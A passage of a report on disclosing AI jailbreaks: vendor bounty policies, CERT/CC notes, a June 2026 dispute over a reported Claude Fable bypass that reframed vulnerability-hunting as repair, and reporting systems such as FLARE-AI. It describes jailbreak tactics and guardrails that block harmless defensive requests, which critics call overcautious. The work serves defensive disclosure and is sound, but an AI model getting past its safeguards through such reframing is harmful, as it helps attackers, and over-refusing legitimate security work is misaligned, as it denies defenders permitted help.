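| Google (Gemini) | Out of scope; separate channel for abuse risks | Out of scope, according to Adversa AI |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Encouraged AI reports; position on jailbreaks unclear | Unclear |
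| Meta (Meta AI) | Encouraged AI reports, but excluded some AI flaws as not consistently reproducible | Unclear |
| X (Grok) | Unclear | HackerOne programme at xAI; position on jailbreaks unclear |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral AI | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's exclusion is older than either CERT/CC note. OpenAI wrote in the original rules of its Bugcrowd bounty, quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." It asked finders to submit them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Piao and colleagues quote nearly the same reasoning from OpenAI's 2025 policy, so the exclusion almost certainly applied that spring. If so, the bounty's rules would have excluded Kuszmar's report even if he had followed his referral to Bugcrowd.

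People who used the form, however, might not get a reply. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user complains that someone who submits a comprehensive report will probably never hear back. That is one person's view, but a finder who gets no reply cannot tell whether the company has read the report and cannot agree a publication date with it.

In July, three months after the April note, OpenAI began inviting selected researchers to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks. The prompt had to get answers to all ten questions in a test on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the exercise for the company's next main model, offering $25,000 for the first single prompt that worked on all ten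 questions and $10,000 to the first team that needed several. Participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

That condition suits a flaw in one company's product, but it fits poorly with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Read literally, it would forbid a participant who broke GPT-5 from telling Google that the same prompt worked on Gemini, or from sending the prompt to CERT/CC. OpenAI could permit either disclosure, but the participant would have to ask.

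In November 2025 OpenAI also ruled out CVE identifiers for jailbreaks. Under its policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company assigns identifiers to technical flaws in its products and refers reports about model behaviour to "dedicated channels." It also generally assigns none to faults on its own servers, which is a second reason a ChatGPT jailbreak would not receive one.

The following March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It again excluded jailbreaks and instead offered private campaigns on certain kinds of harm. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps." SecurityWeek puts the top reward at $7,500.

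Inception would have been a poor candidate for that exception because it had no obvious single fix. Time Bandit might have been a better one, because an engineer could probably have fixed the apparent fault in OpenAI's filter.

OpenAI has since begun offering much more money for reports of ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical finding can now earn a base payment of up to $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. The article does not mention any change for jailbreaks.

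Anthropic started paying for jailbreaks earlier. It wrote in its announcement that it had already been rewarding invited researchers for safety problems in its released models, and was now extending the scheme to universal jailbreaks of a system still in testing. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was therefore slightly too sweeping when it reported that August that no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

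Anthropic was already working on jailbreaks when CERT/CC's notice arrived on 6 March 2025. A month before, it had invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The challenge tested new classifiers, which are filters that block harmful questions, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another round in May, with up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers the company had not yet released. When that round ended, Anthropic opened a further invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites.

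None of these programmes was a natural place to report Inception or Liddle's method. The February challenge was over, the May round had not begun, and both concerned new filters rather than the version of Claude that customers were using. But a finder who didn't want payment could e-mail Anthropic instead. Anthropic excludes the content of prompts and responses from its disclosure policy on HackerOne, but welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate e-mail address if they contain enough detail to reproduce the problem. It lists a different address for the same purpose among its voluntary commitments. Neither text is dated, but Anthropic gave out an address for model safety reports with its August 2024 announcement, so finders could very probably report jailbreaks by e-mail by March 2025.

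By July 2026 Anthropic had added a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The announcement doesn't mention an invitation requirement or a reward. The programme looks easier to enter than the earlier ones but covers only one kind of harm, so someone who finds a jailbreak for drug recipes would presumably still have to report it by e-mail.

The best evidence for Google, Microsoft and Meta is the survey by Piao and colleagues, who collected policies up to August 2025, a few months after the April note. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. It had a separate channel for abuse risks, though it is unclear whether that channel accepted jailbreaks. In August 2026, Adversa AI still cited Google's exclusion as its reason for not reporting a Gemini jailbreak.

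Meta excluded some AI flaws on the ground that they could not be reproduced consistently. Someone who found such a flaw could perhaps have answered that objection by testing it repeatedly, but this would not help at a company that excludes all jailbreaks.

Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws and had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the survey. On paper it was among the best prepared of the eight companies, so its missing entry in the April note looks even less like a problem of finding someone to contact. Copilot is also built on another company's model, and Piao and colleagues warn that people who find flaws in such products may not know which of the two companies to tell. The researchers want companies selling these products either to forward reports to the model's developer or to say clearly whose model they use.

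The survey included DeepSeek but does not name DeepSeek, Mistral AI or X as an example of any profile. They may still have had reporting channels. DeepSeek answered CERT/CC, and xAI later acknowledged Adversa's report of data theft, though it might have treated an ordinary jailbreak differently.

### Whether jailbreaks belong in a bounty

The vendors mainly argue that a bounty pays for a defect an engineer can repair, and a jailbreak usually can't be repaired this way. The same weakness can also be exploited with endless rewordings of a prompt. A company that paid for each one could spend a great deal without making its chatbot much safer, and its security staff might miss serious flaws while sorting through the reports. So it seems sensible to send jailbreaks to the people who train the model, as OpenAI's form was meant to do.

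These are good reasons to exclude jailbreaks from an ordinary security bounty, but vendors apply them inconsistently. Prompt injection also exploits a model's learned behaviour and has no permanent fix, yet it was in scope in 10 of the survey's 14 cases. Unreliable results need not rule out a bounty either, since OpenAI's safety bounty accepts prompt injections against a user's agent if they work at least half the time.

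The more likely reason for the difference is that only prompt injection harms the vendor's own customer. Google's remark about the user's own session fits the usual purpose of a security bounty, which is to protect users and their data, but it doesn't account for harm to people outside the conversation. CERT/CC's concerns about the April jailbreaks included phishing emails and malware, whose victims may never have used the chatbot.

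Companies can deal with endless variants without excluding every jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited their largest rewards to universal jailbreaks, and in the GPT-5 programme only the first success earned the full prize. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks would also filter reports. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then requires and how easy the method is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however clever its wording.

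Anthropic and OpenAI also treat the lack of a quick fix in opposite ways. Under Anthropic's draft, it can raise a jailbreak's severity rating, because attackers will be able to use the method for longer. OpenAI will consider an exception to its bounty rules only if the problem has a discrete fix. Both approaches suit their purposes, since Anthropic's draft is for rating danger and OpenAI's rules are for choosing which reports to pay for. But a company that used only OpenAI's test could reject reports of the jailbreaks it most needed to know about.

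Critics reply that excluding jailbreaks leaves the people who find them with nowhere to report them. Two months before the April note, Goldman (2025) wrote in *AI security risks are in the spotlight* that there was no way to report vulnerabilities arising from a model's unexpected behaviour, and no public database of them. Goldman was covering a report by hackers from the Def Con security conference. In that report, Sven Cattell, founder of the conference's AI Village, called for companies to share and fix AI flaws together.

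The complaint was too strong as a description of individual companies, since OpenAI had its form and Anthropic very probably had its e-mail address. It is more convincing for transferable jailbreaks, because each of those channels reaches only one company. Proposals for a shared reporting body try to fill that gap. The available channels also offered finders much less than a security bounty does. Among the policies in the survey that mentioned AI, 65% promised a response within a stated time, but a finder whom the company redirects to a feedback form may not benefit from that promise.

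Vendors may also underestimate how much the excluded problems matter to the public. Content problems such as toxicity, discrimination and misinformation made up 41% of the incident reports that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. The comparison is rough because the incidents come largely from news coverage, which favours visible harms over less visible security failures. Most of the incidents may also have involved no jailbreak.

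On balance, companies can reasonably decline to pay for most jailbreaks. They have a much weaker case for not answering a detailed report, especially if it shows that the same method works on competitors' products.

### Which companies a coordinator could have reached

CERT/CC was not seeking a reward, as the finder of a jailbreak might, so it mainly needed the companies to provide an address where someone would read the notice and pass it to the people responsible for the model.

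OpenAI's contact file listed a direct disclosure address by April 2025, and CERT/CC had already dealt with the company over the Time Bandit jailbreak. Anthropic had perhaps the most suitable route, with an address for jailbreak reports and staff who were assessing universal jailbreaks that spring. If CERT/CC wrote to Anthropic's general security contact instead, someone there would have had to forward the notice to the address given in Anthropic's policy.

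Google, Microsoft and Meta could also have received a notice through their AI or security programmes. A jailbreak report was less certain to go any further at Google, where staff could have closed the case by applying the published rules. DeepSeek replied, so it must have had a working route. For Mistral AI and X, the only evidence from 2025 is the notification date in the CERT/CC note, which does not show that the notice reached anyone with authority over the model.

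At least six of the eight companies therefore probably had a route that CERT/CC could have used, including three of those that left their entries blank despite having 50 days to respond. Their policies lacked a procedure for handling jailbreak reports after they arrived. Under its November 2025 policy, for example, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of technical flaws within three business days. It also promises to work out a disclosure timeline with the finder once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place, but makes no such promise for jailbreaks.

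## The June 2026 dispute over a reported bypass of Claude Fable

The companies that didn't answer CERT/CC's April notice suffered no visible penalty. But in June 2026, a reported bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable reached the US government, and within about a day officials imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. The government considered the bypass serious, Anthropic considered it trivial, and they had no agreed way to settle the question.

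### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable had strong guardrails against that use and went on general release. Mythos had fewer guardrails and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a similar source who claimed only that the government had not objected.

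Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the reported bypass. Fable refused when they asked it directly to look for software vulnerabilities, but it identified some when they presented the work as repair. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Their sources say that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy brought up the finding on 11 June during a scheduled White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but added that he was worried about every company's most advanced models. According to Axios, however, Amazon called officials that evening specifically to share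 its report, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

It is unclear what the other companies reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* claims that they and Amazon had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking ability. Nobody has published evidence of such a workaround, and Anthropic understood that the government had received just one narrow, potential jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second reported jailbreak by an unnamed researcher. This may have been Pliny, who withheld a jailbreak method the following month.

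The accounts of Friday 12 June also conflict, and most of them come from unnamed people. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Officials complained to Fox Business that they could not reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company's executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

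At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was messaging Fable about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., nine hours after the phone call that Anthropic's source described.

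### How much the bypass had to do with it

Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report, and most news accounts treat the report as the trigger. The government has not confirmed this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns (S&P Global, 2026). The press accounts could still be right, since a phone call could have prompted the evaluation.

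Officials were uneasy about Anthropic before Amazon's researchers found anything. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations it planned to give access to Mythos, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, identified it as SK Telecom, which denies such ties. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

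In the Post's account, the bypass was only the final trigger, after earlier grievances. The Post's reporting relies on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo points out that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. But Lutnick's letter fits the Post's account fairly well. According to Reuters, the letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

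Lutnick's decision to include Mythos is also hard to explain by the bypass alone. Mythos users already had a version with fewer guardrails, so a way around Fable's guardrails gave them little new. Concern about who had access to the model would explain the decision better.

The order in which the models returned suggests officials had both worries. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again after his department evaluated what he called "diversion risks". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable remained restricted. By 30 June, Anthropic had built a new filter against Amazon's technique. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models that day, and Fable returned on 1 July. Amazon's report probably determined when the government acted, and the older dispute over access helps explain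 how far it went.

### Whether the behaviour was a flaw

The government has published very little of its case. The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the jailbreak "was very serious" but that the details were classified. David Sacks, a White House adviser, also called the issue serious but thought it should be easy to resolve. Officials were at least as critical of Anthropic's reaction as of the jailbreak itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed export controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

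There is a reasonable argument for this position. Anthropic itself had warned that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without guardrails, and researchers had found a way past some of Fable's guardrails within three days. Amazon's examples might not have been the worst the technique could produce. An official also told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, a weaker model's ability to reproduce the examples offers little reassurance, because the worry is what the stronger model might do next.

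Anthropic first responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company contrasted this narrow jailbreak with one that would work across many hacking tasks, which no tester had yet found. The statement did not mention the exploit code that Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June.

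Anthropic's later post gives better evidence. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is the company with the most to lose, but other researchers with the same code could repeat the tests. The tests cover only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Trying the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find would have answered the government more directly. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it describes no such test.

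Katie Moussouris rejected the word "jailbreak". She runs Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling flaw reports, and she co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic showed her Amazon's paper, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the test code contained publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and others the researchers had planted. She told The Atlantic that the model was "working as intended" for cyberdefence, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

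More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and wrote that her colleagues had not. Their letter is therefore better evidence of what other models could already do than of what Amazon had found.

Amazon's technique was a jailbreak in the usual sense, although a minor one. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, including requests to find vulnerabilities for defence. The company accepts that the technique got past the filters, and calls the result a borderline case. Moussouris's real objection is to the rule against such requests, because she thinks a model should find vulnerabilities for defence when asked. The public evidence suggests that the bypass was not dangerous, although the classified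 details could change that.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was about half right, since Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. After Fable returned, she was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

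The Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), might have settled the technical question. Kessler said the department assesses such risks there, but the government has not published an assessment of the bypass. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new guardrails and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, specialists in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the guardrails whose failure had alarmed the White House, though they may have formed that opinion only after 12 June.

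### The comparison with April 2025

| | April 2025 note | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Eight services from eight companies | Anthropic alone |
| Private notice | CERT/CC lists notice dates for seven vendors | Amazon told Anthropic, and told officials within about two days of Fable's release |
| Time to respond | 17 to 50 days | 90 minutes according to Anthropic's side; some hours longer according to an official |
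| Who judged severity | CERT/CC, in the published note | The government, on classified grounds, with Anthropic disagreeing |
| Consequence | No known penalty | Both models offline for all users, Fable for just over 18 days |

CERT/CC thought the April jailbreaks posed a greater risk because they worked on so many services, whereas Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding posed less risk because so many models could do the same. Both arguments make sense, because the April jailbreaks produced content that every company was trying to withhold, while in June other models gave the same help without a bypass. But if the behaviour was a dangerous flaw, OpenAI and the maker of Kimi also needed to know about it, and none of the published accounts mentions anyone telling them.

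Amazon took the first step of coordinated disclosure by informing the vendor, Anthropic, but it then told the government before Anthropic had had much time to act. If Amazon had gone through CERT/CC, officials might still have learned of the finding, since CERT/CC can brief its government sponsors early. But they might have received it with a neutral analyst's assessment, rather than mainly from the chief executive of a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

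Nobody has reported an attack that used Amazon's technique, though a 90-minute deadline could make sense if one were already under way. Retraining a filter takes far longer than 90 minutes, so withdrawing the models was probably the only remedy Anthropic could complete in time.

In April 2025, a vendor that disagreed with CERT/CC could publish its objection in the note, as DeepSeek did. Anthropic had to reply on its own website to a classified assessment. It complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and it now wants a common scale for scoring such techniques. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score at or near zero on Anthropic's draft scale, but an official who expected the technique to unlock more would score it much higher. A shared scale would therefore have helped only if both sides had also agreed on the tests and on who should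 run them.

The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review doubts that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Kessler nevertheless told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for showing the government new models before release.

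That may make vendors take bypass reports more seriously, but it could also make them less willing to share them. In *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less inclined to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. But Anthropic, at least, promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to have staff watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

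## Systems for reporting one AI flaw to many companies

Amazon's finding concerned one company's model, and the dispute was over its severity. When a jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots, someone also has to send the details to all of them. CERT/CC did this in April 2025 and has apparently not done it for a jailbreak since. In the summer of 2026, one group of researchers launched a reporting site called FLARE-AI and another proposed a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, but neither could require a company to respond.

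### CERT/CC's later notes on AI tools

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists no jailbreak notes from May to early July 2025. CERT/CC's 2026 listings for late January to late March, late April to early June, 21 July to 19 August, and 8 September to 1 October contain none either. It is less certain whether CERT/CC published any in the periods in between or in the weeks since. People who find jailbreaks may have stopped sending them to CERT/CC, or CERT/CC may have declined them, as it does with some valid reports.

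CERT/CC has continued to cover AI, publishing at least twelve notes on AI tools in 2026. Three of them are about SGLang, a program for running language models on a server. Most of the notes describe ordinary software flaws. For example, *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026) describes an AI personal assistant whose built-in tools let a logged-in user reach internal system data.

A prompt can be part of such a flaw. In MS-Agent, a framework for building AI agents, the computer could run text from an untrusted source as a command, according to VPNCentral's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands*. But the harm there comes from a program running a command it should have blocked, which an engineer can fix.

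CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) shows that a note can do much more for a flaw of this kind. Hugging Face's Transformers is a widely used library for running AI models. Some models come with extra code, and the library is supposed to ask the user's permission before fetching it, but one function wrote the code to the user's disk before asking. The code did not run without permission, but it stayed on the disk even if the user refused, and loading a trusted model later might also load that code.

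CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026 and published 28 days later, on 1 September. At that point Hugging Face's status was Unknown, with no statement or patch, the same as most entries from April 2025. CERT/CC got no statement or patch for MS-Agent either, so vendors also fail to respond to reports of flaws other than jailbreaks.

The rest of the Transformers note was far more useful than the April one. It had a CVE identifier, a range of affected versions and advice on avoiding the problem. By 24 September, CERT/CC's machine-readable file linked to a code change and to Hugging Face's release 5.17.0. CERT/CC also corrected the affected versions from 4.49.0–5.8.1 to 4.57.0–5.16.1. The first range was a serious mistake because it would have reassured people running some of the vulnerable versions, but anyone with the code could discover the error. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), an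 entry in a database of open-source flaws, adds a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and links to 21 downstream records. A company can check its version number against the list to see whether it needs to update, which chatbot customers couldn't do with the April note.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source website that turns one form into a report for many recipients. Researchers from MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and Hugging Face led the work, and Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Strom of the Software Engineering Institute advised them. The project grew out of a campaign that Longpre and Appel (2025) made public in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* on 13 March 2025, a week after CERT/CC sent its first notices about the April jailbreaks.

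Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, including CERT/CC's, in *FLARE-AI* (2026). The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and the team found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that someone reporting a flaw that transfers between models to a dozen organisations could spend a day or more on the forms alone.

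The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Finders wanted a short form, while the companies receiving reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. An AI developer needs to know which version of the model the finder used and how they reached it, because a model such as Claude is available on Anthropic's website, through a developer interface and inside other companies' products. As a compromise, FLARE-AI's form has between 17 and 30 fields, depending on the finder's earlier answers, but requires only six.

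The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site does not accept the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, since possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. Other finders then identify the affected system, describe the flaw, and choose the kinds of harm it might cause. They can also add steps for reproducing it, results from repeated tests, and their plans for publication.

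The site produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that lets software read both the facts in a report and the links between them, such as which company makes the model. The site uses those links to preselect recipients. A finder who names ChatGPT will see OpenAI among the recipients, along with suitable coordinators and databases, and can remove any of them. Finders can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, the site keeps no copy.

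One possible recipient is VINCE, CERT/CC's own platform. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC analysts and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team will review the reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when they think it worthwhile. McIlvenny said this could lead to CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes. If CERT/CC publishes a third jailbreak note, the report behind it could well arrive this way.

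Much of the delivery system is still only planned. Longpre and colleagues describe dozens of recipients to choose from, but Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch on 1 July 2026 that the site was a demonstration and that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. For the others, the site produces a file and a list of where to send it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in the consultation, which is encouraging but does not commit them to accepting reports. Microsoft, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, the other four companies behind the services in the April note, were not consulted.

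It is also too early to know whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found, and the trials uncovered confusing terms and missing options. The team has not tested whether companies receive more reports and handle them faster, and leaves that to future work.

Even when finished, FLARE-AI would leave the hardest decisions to other people. It records when the finder hopes to publish but does not set a binding date for everyone. The finder also chooses the severity rating, and nobody at FLARE-AI checks that the flaw is real. Longpre and colleagues describe a way for recipients to send back progress updates, but each company would first have to connect its own systems.

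A bill in the US House of Representatives would have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a permanent public record of them in a central database, according to *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill and expect such a database to give developers a reason to fix their systems.

### Public channels, a severity rubric and a clearinghouse

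A month after the launch, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, published their proposal in the magazine AI Frontiers. They start with changes each developer could make alone. Each would accept jailbreak reports all year, for many kinds of harm, and publish its rubric for grading them in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Ideally, a finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. Developers would also regularly share data on jailbreaks and defences, using an agreement the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged among members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

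They would keep non-disclosure agreements but narrow them. A finder would have to keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected vendors immediately. This last exception matters most for transferable jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty program for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons currently forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent.

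Anthropic's own programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 suggests that the looser terms can work. It pays nothing, but according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. They suspect that Anthropic is much more open about cyberattacks than about biology because of pressure from the June shutdown, rather than the nature of the risk.

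Google considers disclosure programmes less useful for jailbreaks because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's fix in June 2026 partly supports both views, since it took less than three weeks but also blocked more harmless requests.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to be set up later. It would accept reports from finders whose identity it has checked, and grade the reports on one rubric written with all the leading developers. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterwards it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund that the developers pay into, and release figures on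 how often each model was jailbroken, how seriously, and how long the fix took.

The proposal names CERT/CC as its model and FLARE-AI as a first step. CERT/CC already takes reports, coordinates vendors and publishes, so the proposal's additions are the common grading, the money and the repair times. It does not settle who would run the organisation. Gleave's FAR.AI could gain testing work from such a body, though he does not propose that FAR.AI run it.

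### Scoring one jailbreak against many models

Two databases already do part of the grading. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for AI, accepts jailbreaks of any company's model and coordinates with the vendors. Its *Public Disclosures* gives each published case a short description, a severity rating and often the highest score the jailbreak achieved in testing. One entry has a maximum score of 98 but a severity of Low, presumably because a jailbreak can work very reliably and still produce little that is dangerous.

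The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of AI failures, has published some of 0DIN's results model by model. AVID's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via “Technical Field Guide” Tactic* covers a jailbreak that obtained instructions for making an illegal drug. 0DIN tested it on 19 models from nine companies, including every company on CERT/CC's Inception list except Microsoft. Scores ranged from 50, for one model each from Meta and Mistral AI, to 95, for Alibaba's Qwen Max. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 64 and its GPT-4.1 91, so a single status for OpenAI would not show the difference between them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 91, although Anthropic's models had been the hardest to jailbreak with verse.

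AVID does not define the score or give the number of attempts, so 91 may be a success rate or a measure of how complete the answers were. The comparison between models is still more informative than CERT/CC's bare list of services. But the record lacks information that CERT/CC tries to collect about when vendors were notified, how they replied and whether they fixed the flaw. Combining the two kinds of information would be fairly easy, since AVID already lists ordinary software flaws, with their CVE identifiers, in the same index as its own entries.

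### The April 2025 case under the new systems

If FLARE-AI and the clearinghouse had both existed on 6 March 2025 and had worked as their designers intend, Kuszmar would have filled in one form for Inception, naming eight services. The site would have preselected all eight companies and CERT/CC. Liddle would have filled in another form. The table shows how the main defects in the April record would have changed.

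| Defect in April 2025 | FLARE-AI | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and X received later notice | Fixed if the finder named their products at the start | Fixed by simultaneous notice |
| Microsoft had no entry | Microsoft would get the report, but not necessarily an entry | Microsoft would get the report and appear in the figures |
| No success rates or model versions | Space for both, but finders could leave out the success rates | Probably fixed by common grading |
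| DeepSeek's status contradicted the text | Not fixed | Independent grading could expose the error |
| Six vendors made no statement | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| No evidence of the claimed repairs | Not fixed | Fixed if it measured repair times itself |
| The CSAF file named only DeepSeek | Not fixed in CERT/CC's file | Not part of the proposal |

The largest gain from FLARE-AI would have been more time for X, which could have had 50 days instead of 17 if Kuszmar and Liddle had already tried Grok by 6 March. If they did not try it until April, a form could not have alerted X any sooner. A clearinghouse that ran each new jailbreak against all the leading chatbots could still have alerted X earlier, as could CERT/CC, which McIlvenny expects to look across platforms when FLARE-AI reports come in.

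Separate forms might also have made DeepSeek's entry clearer. Each jailbreak would have had its own report and identifier, so if DeepSeek had answered only one, it would almost certainly have been obvious that the other was still open.

If the report had gone everywhere at once, each of the eight companies might have asked Kuszmar directly for a different publication date, and CERT/CC would have had to persuade all of them and Kuszmar to keep to one. He could have avoided this by sending the report only to CERT/CC, but the case would then have gone through much the same procedure as it did in 2025.

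FLARE-AI would have done little for the programs customers use to collect advisories. Its own file would have named all eight services, and Longpre and colleagues say FLARE-AI can convert reports to CSAF. But those programs collect CERT/CC's advisory, which identifies vendors rather than specific products and would still have left out the six companies with the status Unknown.

The clearinghouse would have fixed more if it had accepted the case. But CERT/CC had rated both jailbreaks as low severity on their own, so a rubric that scored only the danger of the answers might have ranked Inception near the bottom. To catch cases like this one, the rubric would also have to include the number of affected companies.

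### Objections

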